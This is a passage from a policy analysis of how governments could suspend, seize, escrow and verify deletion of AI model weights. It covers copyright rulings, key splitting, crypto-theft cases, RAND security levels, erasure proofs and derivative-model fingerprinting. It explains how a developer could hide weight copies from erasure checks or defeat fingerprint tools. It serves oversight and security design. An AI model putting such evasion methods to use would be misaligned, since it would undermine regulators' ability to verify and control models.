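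A developer whose model the government suspends still has the weights. Courts decide whether most such restrictions are takings by weighing the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. A few weeks offline would rarely justify compensation, though a developer could fairly point out that a model, unlike land, becomes obsolete.

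### Whether weights are property

All these rules depend on weights being property, which is not obvious. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that developers probably do not own copyright in weights under US law. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of individual values. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

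The best counter-argument is that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, and nobody writes weights in that way. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a database, because developers rarely own the training data and mostly collect it automatically.

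A developer that lacks copyright can still have a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The weights of a hosted model should normally qualify. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property. If the government copied the weights and left the originals in place, the developer might lose very little, but a leak of the government's copy could destroy nearly all of the secret's value.

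Trade-secret protection ends when a developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, for instance, would have little property left to defend in Kimi K3's downloadable weights, although free-speech law might protect their publication. After Llama's weights spread online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting them. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as more copies appeared and people contested the notices.

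The lack of copyright also weakens the licence terms that could help carry out a European recall. A bank that signed a contract promising to delete a recalled model is probably bound by it, but someone who obtained the weights from the bank never agreed to that contract. Without copyright, the developer has far fewer grounds to sue that person.

The US government can take intangible property through forfeiture, as it has with large amounts of bitcoin. But moving bitcoin to a government account takes it away from the previous owner, whereas a developer whose weights are copied still has them. One untested solution would be to forfeit the trade secret itself, so that the government became its legal owner and could sue the developer for continuing to use it. A single judgment would then cover every copy the developer holds, though it would not help anyone find those copies.

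### Impoundment and destruction under section 503

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court impound copies allegedly made or used unlawfully while an infringement case is pending, on terms it considers reasonable. In its final judgment, the court may order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies it has found unlawful. Both powers extend to plates, moulds, masters and "other articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. Both are discretionary, so a court could let a developer keep running a model under conditions.

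The Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. Printed books and hard drives both qualify. If a model's weights contain a newspaper story in a form that a user can extract, the drive holding them could be a copy of the story, but there is no copy to impound if the model learned only general facts and patterns from it. The claimant could also argue under the provision on "other articles" that the model works like a printing plate, but the model would still have to be capable of reproducing the protected work.

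A developer that wants copyright in its weights could train a model to memorise its own text and then describe the weights as a compressed copy of that text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this in court, because copyright owners use the same argument to claim that models are illegal.

Section 503 is a remedy for copyright owners, so a safety regulator cannot use it. Prosecutors can seek forfeiture for criminal copyright infringement, but they must prove that the infringement was wilful. Neither remedy depends on whether the model has caused harm.

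### The Munich and London rulings

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England each decided whether a model was an unlawful copy of works in its training data. They reached different results, largely because the claimants made different arguments.

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's models 4 and 4o | Stable Diffusion, an image generator |
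| Claim about the weights | They contained the lyrics of nine songs | Making them in the UK would have infringed copyright |
| Ruling | Memorised lyrics in the weights are a reproduction | Weights that do not store the works are not an "infringing copy" |
| Order on this claim | Stop reproducing the lyrics in the models | None |
| Appeal | To the Munich Higher Regional Court | To the Court of Appeal |

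GEMA manages music rights in Germany. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. Web search was switched off in the customised versions they used. The answers contained recognisable versions of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that users could provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a 13-part riddle whose answers produced lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA, because GEMA's questions had needed no such steering. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

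*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the Munich judgment, compares the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a song although compression discards part of the sound. GEMA had to show only that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, not which weights held which lyrics or how memorisation works. The court accepted that Germany's text and data mining exception covers copies developers make while preparing training data, but not copies that remain in the trained model.

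In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction far beyond its purpose and treated an accident of training as copying. This objection has some force when a model repeats a few phrases after elaborate prompting, but much less when it produces most of a verse in response to a plain request for a song's lyrics.

Getty had dropped its claim over the training itself and argued that the model was an unlawful import. Under the UK statute, an imported "article" can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* explains that Getty did not claim the model contained any of its pictures, because Getty read the statute as not requiring this. The judge disagreed, writing that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in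 Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

The judge did accept that an "article" can be intangible, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. The American court in *ClearCorrect* had refused to read "article" that way in a trade statute. The UK judge also found that offering the weights for download in the UK, where people then downloaded them, amounted to importing them (Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Weights that did contain copies could therefore be unlawful imports.

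The two rulings can be reconciled despite their different results. Both courts asked whether the model contained the work, but only the Munich court had evidence that it did. An American judge could follow both under section 503 by treating a model as a copy of only the works it had memorised, not of everything it was trained on.

### What the Munich order requires

LG München I set fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, or up to six months' detention. GEMA could enforce the order on the models before the appeal if it provided €200,000 in security. The court did not order OpenAI to destroy anything. German law lets copyright owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless this would be disproportionate, but GEMA had instead asked for an injunction, information and damages.

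In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the law firm Bird & Bird suggests that a developer could comply by filtering outputs, obtaining licences and retraining future versions. A filter would help with the order's ban on ChatGPT displaying the lyrics. It would probably not satisfy the part about the models, because the court reasoned that a copy is still a copy even if extracting it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights.

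OpenAI could also move the models out of Germany. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order covers storage on infrastructure in Germany, and OpenAI has servers elsewhere in Europe. A victory for Getty would leave a similar gap. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, expects that it would affect the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion but presumably not the web version, whose weights stay on foreign servers. Copyright could then fail to restrict the web version, even though the developer could switch it off more easily than it could recall downloaded copies.

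Neither ruling is final, and the Munich appeal is pending. A related case, C-250/25, has gone to the EU's Court of Justice (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). An adviser to that court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). Liability for answers would not by itself make the weights unlawful.

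In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London allowed Getty to appeal on all its grounds because the question was new and had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. According to the High Court's ruling, Stability had already retired every version of the models in dispute. OpenAI had likewise withdrawn model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the Munich judgment.

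### American cases and later models

No US court is known to have impounded or destroyed a model under section 503. The *New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models when it sued in 2023. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors, the court did not analyse whether weights are copies, and treated memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for their books (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Anthropic's 2025 settlement with another group of authors required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated book files, but not to delete any models.

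A developer can avoid section 503 by showing that its training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the outcomes open to US courts as ranging from no liability to a complete shutdown of generative AI. Most judges will probably choose something well short of a shutdown, because section 503 leaves the decision to them and a payment can compensate the owner of a few memorised texts.

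Even a successful order might not cover derivative models. If a developer trains a second model on the first one's answers after filtering out copied text, the second may contain no recognisable copy of any copyrighted work. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose that once a court has found a model's training unlawful, it should presume that models principally derived from it are tainted too. A developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its model had an independent origin, rebuilding the model, or showing that it had removed the unlawful influence.

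This proposal is attractive for a safety regulator because it puts the burden of proof on the company that has the training records. An agency trying to trace models derived from a dangerous one would face the same difficulty as a novelist trying to trace the use of a book in training. But the presumption, like the FTC's wording, could cover many harmless products.

Copyright would also be an unreliable way to keep a dangerous model offline, because the copyright owner decides whether to continue the case. If OpenAI bought a licence for the nine songs, GEMA would have no reason to object to the models, even if the models were dangerous.

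## Keeping weights in escrow or government custody without leaking them

A government that seizes a model or acquires it through forfeiture has to store the weights until a court or agency decides what to do with them. Anyone who copies the file gets a working model, and the government may never notice, because the original is still there. A third party that holds weights in escrow has the same problem.

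### Three ways to hold the weights

The simplest arrangement is a preservation order, which leaves the weights with the developer. H.R. 9917 would require developers to preserve the weights whenever officials ordered an emergency shutdown. The developer could seal the weights by saving the exact version involved in the incident to offline storage and giving the court a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so investigators could later check that they had the right file.

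A neutral agent, such as an escrow company, could instead hold an encrypted copy of the weights, or only the keys to decrypt them. Or the government could take a copy itself.

| Arrangement | Who could leak, copy or misuse the weights | Can the developer still use its own copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps sealed weights | The developer's staff, contractors and cloud partners, and anyone who hacks them | Yes, unless the order also forbids it |
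| Agent holds an encrypted copy | The same people, plus the agent's staff if they also obtain the key | Yes, unless the developer deletes them |
| Agent holds only the keys | Anyone who kept an unencrypted copy or a spare key; the agent's staff if they also obtain the encrypted file | No, if every copy is encrypted and the developer has no key |
| Government takes a copy | Officials, their contractors and foreign spies, plus the developer's people if it keeps its copies | Yes, unless the order requires deletion |

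Giving a second custodian a copy of the weights adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose the chance of a leak in a given year is 2% at the developer and 3% at the custodian, and the two are independent. If both hold the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 4.9%. If the developer deletes its copies, the chance falls to 3%, which is still higher than the 2% if only the developer held them. On security grounds alone, a transfer makes sense only if the custodian protects the weights better than the developer does. A court might still order one if it thought the developer would secretly run the model, or if the developer was going bankrupt and could no longer pay its security staff.

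Investigators may be able to test a model without a copy of its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. This kept the weights hidden from the institute and the questions hidden from Anthropic. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. OpenMined would have to scale up the method for the largest models. In the trial, each side could refuse any computation, so after an incident a court would have to order the developer to allow the tests.

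### Software escrow and its release conditions

Businesses have used escrow for software for decades. A hospital that depends on a small company's record-keeping program may worry that the company will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to maintain it. The company therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, under a contract that allows the agent to release it to the hospital in certain cases, usually if the company goes bankrupt, stops supporting the program, or seriously fails to maintain it.

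If the hospital believes one of these things has happened, it notifies the agent. The developer has a fixed period in which to object, and a dispute goes to arbitration or court. If the developer doesn't object, the agent hands over the code, which the hospital may normally use only to maintain its own system. Many agents also offer to check the deposit, because developers sometimes hand over incomplete or outdated code. The checks range from opening the files to building the whole program from them.

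A hospital uses escrow to make sure it can keep using software, while the developer goes on using its own copy. A regulator would use escrow to keep a model away from its developer, so an ordinary escrow contract would do little for the regulator without an order covering the developer's other copies.

The release conditions would also have to cover more outcomes, because the agent might release the weights to investigators for particular tests, return them to the developer, or destroy them. The contract could allow a return only after independent evaluators find that the developer has fixed the fault. It should also set a deadline for the regulator's decision and specify what the agent does if the regulator misses it. The contract would also need to cover the agent's own bankruptcy or a break-in at its premises.

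An escrow that starts after an incident must account for every unencrypted copy that already exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses avoiding this problem through model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model on authorised hardware, but could not use it anywhere else until an oversight body granted a key. The developer could still run the model internally, so model locking would control release much better than secret use.

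The chips are not yet secure enough for this either. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. A developer that wanted to extract its own weights would have physical access to the chips, since they would be in its own building.

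### Splitting a key

An escrow agent that holds the whole key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights without asking anyone. To prevent this, several people can each hold a share of the key, created with a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The key is the line's value at x = 0. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

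| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Remainder after dividing by 11 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 1 | 10 | 10 | (1,10) |
| Regulator | 2 | 13 | 2 | (2,2) |
| Developer's nominee | 3 | 16 | 5 | (3,5) |

Any two holders can recover the key:

- **Court and regulator.** From (1,10) to (2,2) the value changes by −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3. Going back one step from (1,10) gives 10 − 3 = 7.
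- **Regulator and nominee.** From (2,2) to (3,5) the value rises by 3. Going back two steps from (2,2) gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.
- **Court and nominee.** From (1,10) to (3,5) the value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. The slope is again 3, and the key is 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The court knows that the line passes through (1,10), but the key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the court can do no better than guess at random, however fast its computer is.

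Real schemes use a key of perhaps 256 binary digits and a correspondingly large prime number in place of 11. To require three holders instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Splitting a key among three holders, so that any two can recover it, protects against one holder being dishonest, being hacked or losing a share. It does not protect against two holders who conspire, or against an unencrypted copy of the weights left on a forgotten server. The basic method also cannot detect a false share, which produces the wrong key, but later versions can.

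The scheme is also vulnerable when the key is created and when it is used. Whoever creates the key could keep a copy, and when the holders combine their shares, the whole key exists again on some computer. The holders can instead decrypt the file jointly without assembling the key, but the decrypted weights must still be on some machine before anyone can run the model. The holders therefore need to trust that machine and the people operating it.

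### Thefts of seized cryptocurrency

Police forces have more than a decade of experience with valuable secrets that a thief can steal by copying. Anyone who knows a bitcoin's private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, can control the coin. An officer who copies the key while seizing the coins can take them later from anywhere.

Shaun Bridges, a US Secret Service agent on a Baltimore task force, helped investigate Silk Road, an online drug market. He first stole bitcoin from the site using access belonging to someone named Green. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to taking more than $800,000 worth and was sentenced to 71 months. Carl Force, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent on the same investigation, pleaded guilty that July to charges including money laundering based partly on the theft of government property, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

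Bridges then stole from the government's wallet. Fortune (2016) reports that in April 2015 the Justice Department learned he might have kept a private key to coins the task force had seized in 2014, and urged the Secret Service to move them. The theft took place three months later. Bridges admitted using a private key to transfer about 1,600 bitcoin, then worth about $700,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Secret Service Agent Sentenced in Scheme Related to Silk Road Investigation*. He received another 24 months in prison and had to forfeit about 1,500 bitcoin and some cash, worth $10.4 million by then.

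The Secret Service could have prevented the second theft by moving the coins to a new wallet, which would have made the old key useless. A custodian of model weights can encrypt them again with a new key, but someone who saved both the old key and the old encrypted file can still open that file.

More recent losses had other causes. Prosecutors in Gwangju, South Korea, kept about 320 bitcoin from a gambling site in five USB-powered wallets inside a sealed vault, according to DL News. In August 2025 investigators entered the wallets' recovery phrases, lists of words that anyone can use to recreate the private keys, on a fake website, according to The Block's *Hacker returns $21 million in stolen bitcoin to South Korean authorities*. The thief could then take the bitcoin without opening the vault. Financial News' *320 Seized Bitcoins Stolen from Prosecutors' Wallet ‘Voluntarily Returned’ After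 Six Months* (2026) reports that the bitcoin was worth about 40 billion won at the time and that observers could not rule out an insider.

Nobody noticed the theft for months. The Block dates the discovery to December, while Financial News (2026), citing the prosecutors, gives 16 January 2026. The prosecutors then traced the coins to a wallet and had exchanges block transactions from it. The thief returned everything in February, and the prosecutors sold the coins for 31.6 billion won, or $21.5 million (The Block's *South Korean prosecutors sell $21.5 million in seized bitcoin* (2026)). Police in Seoul lost about $2 million of bitcoin in similar circumstances.

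In March 2026, the FBI arrested a government contractor named John Daghita over the alleged theft of cryptocurrency worth more than $46 million from the US Marshals Service, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FBI Nabs Contractor for Allegedly Stealing Crypto From Marshals* (2026). His father reportedly runs a company with a $4 million contract to help the service sell seized cryptocurrency, according to Fortune (2026). eSecurity Planet's *FBI Arrests Suspect in $46M U.S. Marshals Crypto Theft* explains that the case became public because an independent investigator known as ZachXBT had traced about $23 million from government-linked wallets to addresses he believed Daghita controlled.

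Former FBI agent Patrick Yaroch pleaded guilty to stealing about $2.47 million through roughly 100 transfers linked to 35 investigations (Thompson, 2026, *Former FBI Agent Pleads Guilty to Stealing $2.47M in Crypto*). In Britain, a former officer also went to prison for stealing 50 seized bitcoin (Daodu, 2026, *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin*).

In most of these cases, the thief had access through work or tricked staff. Requiring two people to approve each transfer would have made nearly all the thefts harder. Fifty coins is a tiny loss beside the 61,245 that the UK government holds. A custodian of weights can't treat a single theft as a small loss, because a thief who gets one copy of a model has all of it.

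Cryptocurrency was also easier to guard in other ways. Bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger, which let ZachXBT and the Korean prosecutors follow the money, and exchanges could refuse to handle the coins. No such ledger records copies of a model, and a thief who returns the weights can keep a copy. However, a terabyte of weights is too large to write on a piece of paper, as someone could with a bitcoin key, and a stolen model is harder to sell than bitcoin. Encrypting the weights keeps some of the protection that their size provides, since a thief then needs both the large file and the small key.

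### The rules for dangerous pathogens

Like model weights and unlike bitcoin, pathogens can be copied, since a thief can grow more from a single vial. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register with the government before possessing them, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory of the agents it stores, get approval before transferring any, and report a theft or loss immediately.

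If the government suspends or revokes the registration, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents and secure them against theft, loss or release. It must then follow official instructions, which can include transferring the agents to another registered laboratory or destroying them. The laboratory can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the registration of the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems decontaminating its wastewater. The laboratory resumed limited work that November. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator stop a model and have its weights secured in place on the same day. The developer would already know what to do, and the regulator could take longer to decide whether to order the weights transferred or destroyed.

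The rules also discourage law-enforcement agencies from becoming custodians. A federal agency that seizes a select agent must transfer it to an eligible laboratory or destroy it as soon as practicable. Police who seized a server containing stolen weights could likewise pass the server to a custodian the government had already approved, instead of leaving it in an evidence room for years.

Registered laboratories still make serious mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had sent live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories, believing it had killed the bacteria. A year earlier, workers clearing a government storage room in Maryland had found vials of smallpox from the 1950s that no one knew were there. An AI company can lose track of an old checkpoint just as easily, and copying one takes far less skill than growing a virus.

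### How secure a custodian would have to be

RAND defined five security levels for model weights in 2024, according to the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of the protection required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security and access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Tracking copies across the company's network |
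| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Approval from several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits total output to, for instance, 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, armed guards, and no more than 50 gigabytes leaving each month |

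At SL5's limit, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leave the network. RAND thought SL5 was impossible to reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed considerably about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

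RAND did not decide which level a particular model needs, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, argues that companies should protect their riskiest internal models against at least the state hackers that SL4 is meant to stop. It puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began.

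Thiergart and colleagues would apply SL5 to a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they also cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the models could exist before companies can protect them to that level. Their draft standard would bar anyone from being alone with the hardware and require two people to authorise important operations on the weights. These rules address the weakness that Bridges exploited. RAND's experts estimated that a crime syndicate trying to bribe an insider would have a 60% to 80% chance of success, and that the most capable states would have a chance above 80%.

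No regulator has publicly shown that it could protect a leading model's weights even at SL4. RAND's benchmark for that level includes a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with capable state hackers. A regulator could not assemble such a team in the days after an incident. The European Commission has begun asking developers how they protect their weights, but its own rules require only "appropriate" security from the outside experts it appoints.

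*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible US security regulator. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department that would inspect developers, try to break into their systems and have the power to suspend their operations. The researchers studied seven security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and found that regimes worked less well if they lacked expertise, resources or means of enforcement. The institute would supervise developers' security, but a government could require any escrow agent to meet the same standards.

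RAND's higher security levels also conflict with escrow. SL4 forbids all third-party access to the weights. SL5 rules out any system for recovering a lost key, so losing the key means losing the data permanently. An escrow agent that held only an encrypted file might satisfy SL4, since it could not read the weights. But a scheme that lets two of three holders recover the key looks very much like the recovery system that SL5 prohibits. A government that wanted both escrow and SL5 would have to accept some extra risk of theft or some risk of losing the model permanently.

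SL5 requires the same level of protection as top-secret intelligence, so intelligence agencies come closest to having suitable buildings and staff. But they lose files too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Criminals and foreign states soon reused them, including in the WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

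Custody becomes harder still if an order also covers the research needed to rebuild a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. An escrow agent could hold the training code, but the researchers would still remember how they trained the model.

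### Whether a government would use what it seized

A government with a working copy of a powerful model might be tempted to run it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models is a reason to worry about this. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that this kind of conflict "does not arise when the government controls the weights". That may be convenient for a government that runs its own model, but if the government has seized the model, the developer can no longer refuse uses it objects to.

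The custodian with the best security may also have the strongest reason to use a seized model, even if its officials have good motives. Suppose a regulator seized a model because it was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and gave it to an intelligence agency because no one else could guard it. The agency would then hold a tool ideal for its own work, and could sincerely argue that leaving it unused endangered the country.

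The usual reply is that no single body should be able to decrypt the weights. A technical custodian could keep the encrypted file while a court, the regulator and the developer's nominee each held a share of the key. Each use would require a court order, similar to a search warrant, naming the purpose, the people involved and the time allowed. The tests could run in an enclave that logged them for the developer's lawyers to inspect. An agency could then not start using the model secretly, and an official would need accomplices to steal it.

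This protection depends on how independent the people holding the shares are. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities listen in. Two agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip. Critics objected that both agencies, one in the Commerce Department and the other in the Treasury, answered to the president.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a proposal to hold the identities of people behind AI agents in escrow in China. The paper accepts that splitting keys among several parties gives the best protection against abuse, but notes that the state would in practice appoint those parties, which makes their independence "institutional, not mathematical". It recommends against using escrow unless someone can show that judges constrain the authority holding it.

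In the United States, court control would require a new statute, at least for orders like the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2026 without going to a judge. A later Congress could weaken that statute, or a court could defer to claims of national security. Split custody therefore protects well against a rogue official or a single overreaching agency, but much less well against a government whose branches agree.

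The number of shares required to recover the key matters as much as who holds them. In the example with the key 7, the court and the regulator could recover the key without the developer's nominee. Requiring all three shares would let the nominee veto government use, but it would also let the developer obstruct an investigation, and losing one share would make the weights unrecoverable.

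## Proving that weights have been deleted or are not being run

An order that takes a model's weights away from its developer fails if even one copy survives. A regulator might need proof that a particular file has been deleted, that no other copy exists, that no derivative model survives, or that the model is not running. Evidence for one does not establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be true |
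|---|---|---|
| This file is gone | A test showing that the drive holds nothing else, or a shredded drive | A backup in another building holds the same weights |
| No other copy exists | An inventory of copies, access logs and a search of the company's storage | A fine-tuned version with most of the same abilities survives |
| No derivative model survives | Tests comparing the company's other models with the original | Someone is running a copy that the inventory missed |
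| The model is not running | Inspections, electricity measurements and records of network traffic | The weights are intact and the service could restart within hours |

To comply with a suspension order, the holder of the weights only has to prove that the model is not running. Compliance with a deletion order is much harder to prove, because the evidence must cover the weight file, its copies and usually its derivatives.

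### Proving that a device holds nothing else

A drive's own report that it is empty is worth little, because whoever controls the drive can make it report anything. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a better test for small devices such as wireless sensors:

1. The verifier generates as much random data as the device has writable memory, and sends it to the device.
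2. The device writes this data over everything it holds. Random data cannot be compressed, so there is no room for anything else.
3. The device uses the last few bytes it received as a key to compute a keyed digest of the rest. The digest is a short number that depends on the key and on every bit of the data.
4. The verifier computes the digest from its own copy of the data. If the two digests match, the device must have stored all the data.

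The device must receive the key after all the data. With an ordinary hash, it could update its calculation as each piece of data arrived and then discard the piece, leaving its old contents in place. Without the key, it can't start the calculation, so it has to keep all the data until the key arrives.

Perito and Tsudik tested the method on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the digest took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the type of digest.

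An AI company would have a lot of storage to fill. Filling 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the company left one terabyte unfilled, it could hide a trillion-parameter model there at one byte per parameter.

The verifier can save time by checking a random sample of blocks once the drives are supposed to be full. If one terabyte in 100 is unfilled, each check has a 1% chance of hitting unfilled space, so 512 checks would find it about 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.99^512). (Perito and Tsudik print 99.94% for the same figures, apparently by mistake.) If the company had compressed the model to 2.5 bits per weight, it would need to leave only about 0.31 terabytes unfilled, and 512 checks would detect this about 80% of the time. Reaching 99.4% again would take about 1,650 checks.

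This assumes the verifier knows about all the storage. If the server has 101 terabytes and the company declares 100, every declared block will pass and the model can stay on the undeclared terabyte. Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has altered the hardware and that the device gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor with a fixed memory, but not for a data centre where staff can plug in another drive.

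Flash drives are also hard to check because they contain spare memory that the computer cannot see, often around 7% of the visible capacity. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to check deletion on flash is to read every physical block, but the time and cost would be enormous. A server could also evade the test by sending the random data to another machine and fetching it back when the verifier asked for the digest. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents versions of the test that still work as long as the link to the other machine is relatively slow. Links inside a data centre are very fast, so an inspector would probably have to unplug them.

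Shredding the drives would prove just as much as proving they were erased, usually with less effort, so a proof of erasure is mainly useful when the company wants to keep the hardware.

### Copies that nobody declared

Testing a company's known drives cannot show that it has no copies of the weights elsewhere. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a server cannot prove it has no secret backup, because copying ordinary data leaves no detectable trace. The paper's solution is to store the data in quantum states from the beginning, so it doesn't work for weights that already exist as ordinary files.

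Access logs are the most useful substitute. They can record who opened the weights, when, and how much data moved where. This could help investigators find a checkpoint that a research team copied and forgot. But the company's administrators can usually alter the logs, and someone may have made a copy on a machine that kept no logs. A regulator could require developers to give an outside party a hash of each day's log, so that nobody could rewrite it unnoticed after an incident. The logs would then be much better evidence about recorded copies, but they still couldn't prove that there are no unrecorded ones.

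### Destroying the encryption key

If a company has encrypted every stored copy of the weights, it can make them all useless by destroying the key, including backups that nobody can find. The key may be only 32 bytes long, so the company could keep it in a small device with a fixed memory, for which a proof of erasure is practical. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020) suggests such proofs for hardware wallets, the devices that hold the keys to bitcoin.

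Destroying the key fails if someone has saved the key or a decrypted copy of the weights. Running a model creates such copies. *CloakLM* explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory even in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, where the hardware controls which programs may read them. The company would therefore have to destroy the key and also shut down the servers to clear that memory.

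Like model locking, key destruction depends on encrypting the weights long before any incident, ideally during training. If a company has prepared properly, destroying the key is probably the best available way to delete a model.

### Tests for derivative models

Investigators can compare either weights or answers to find models made from the original. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes and stores a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative's sample still closely resembles its parent's.

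The tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These samples are small. A tool that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 50 would still have more than a 10% chance of making no errors in 107 comparisons. The tool also handles merged models, and estimated the proportions in one merge of three models to within 0.011 of the published recipe.

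Its weaknesses would matter more against a company that was hiding something. It found no match for a model that its makers had expanded from 32 layers to 48, and a developer can defeat three of its four similarity measures by rearranging the weights.

If investigators cannot get a suspect model's weights, they can use its answers to questions to check whether it derives from a known model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong, because unrelated models often agree on a right answer but seldom choose the same unusual wrong one. Across 770 pairings of 56 public models, the method found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best of four rival methods found about 19% at the same false-positive rate. The derivatives included fine-tuned, merged and compressed models. The tests covered only models with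 at most 14 billion parameters and did not include a developer trying to evade detection.

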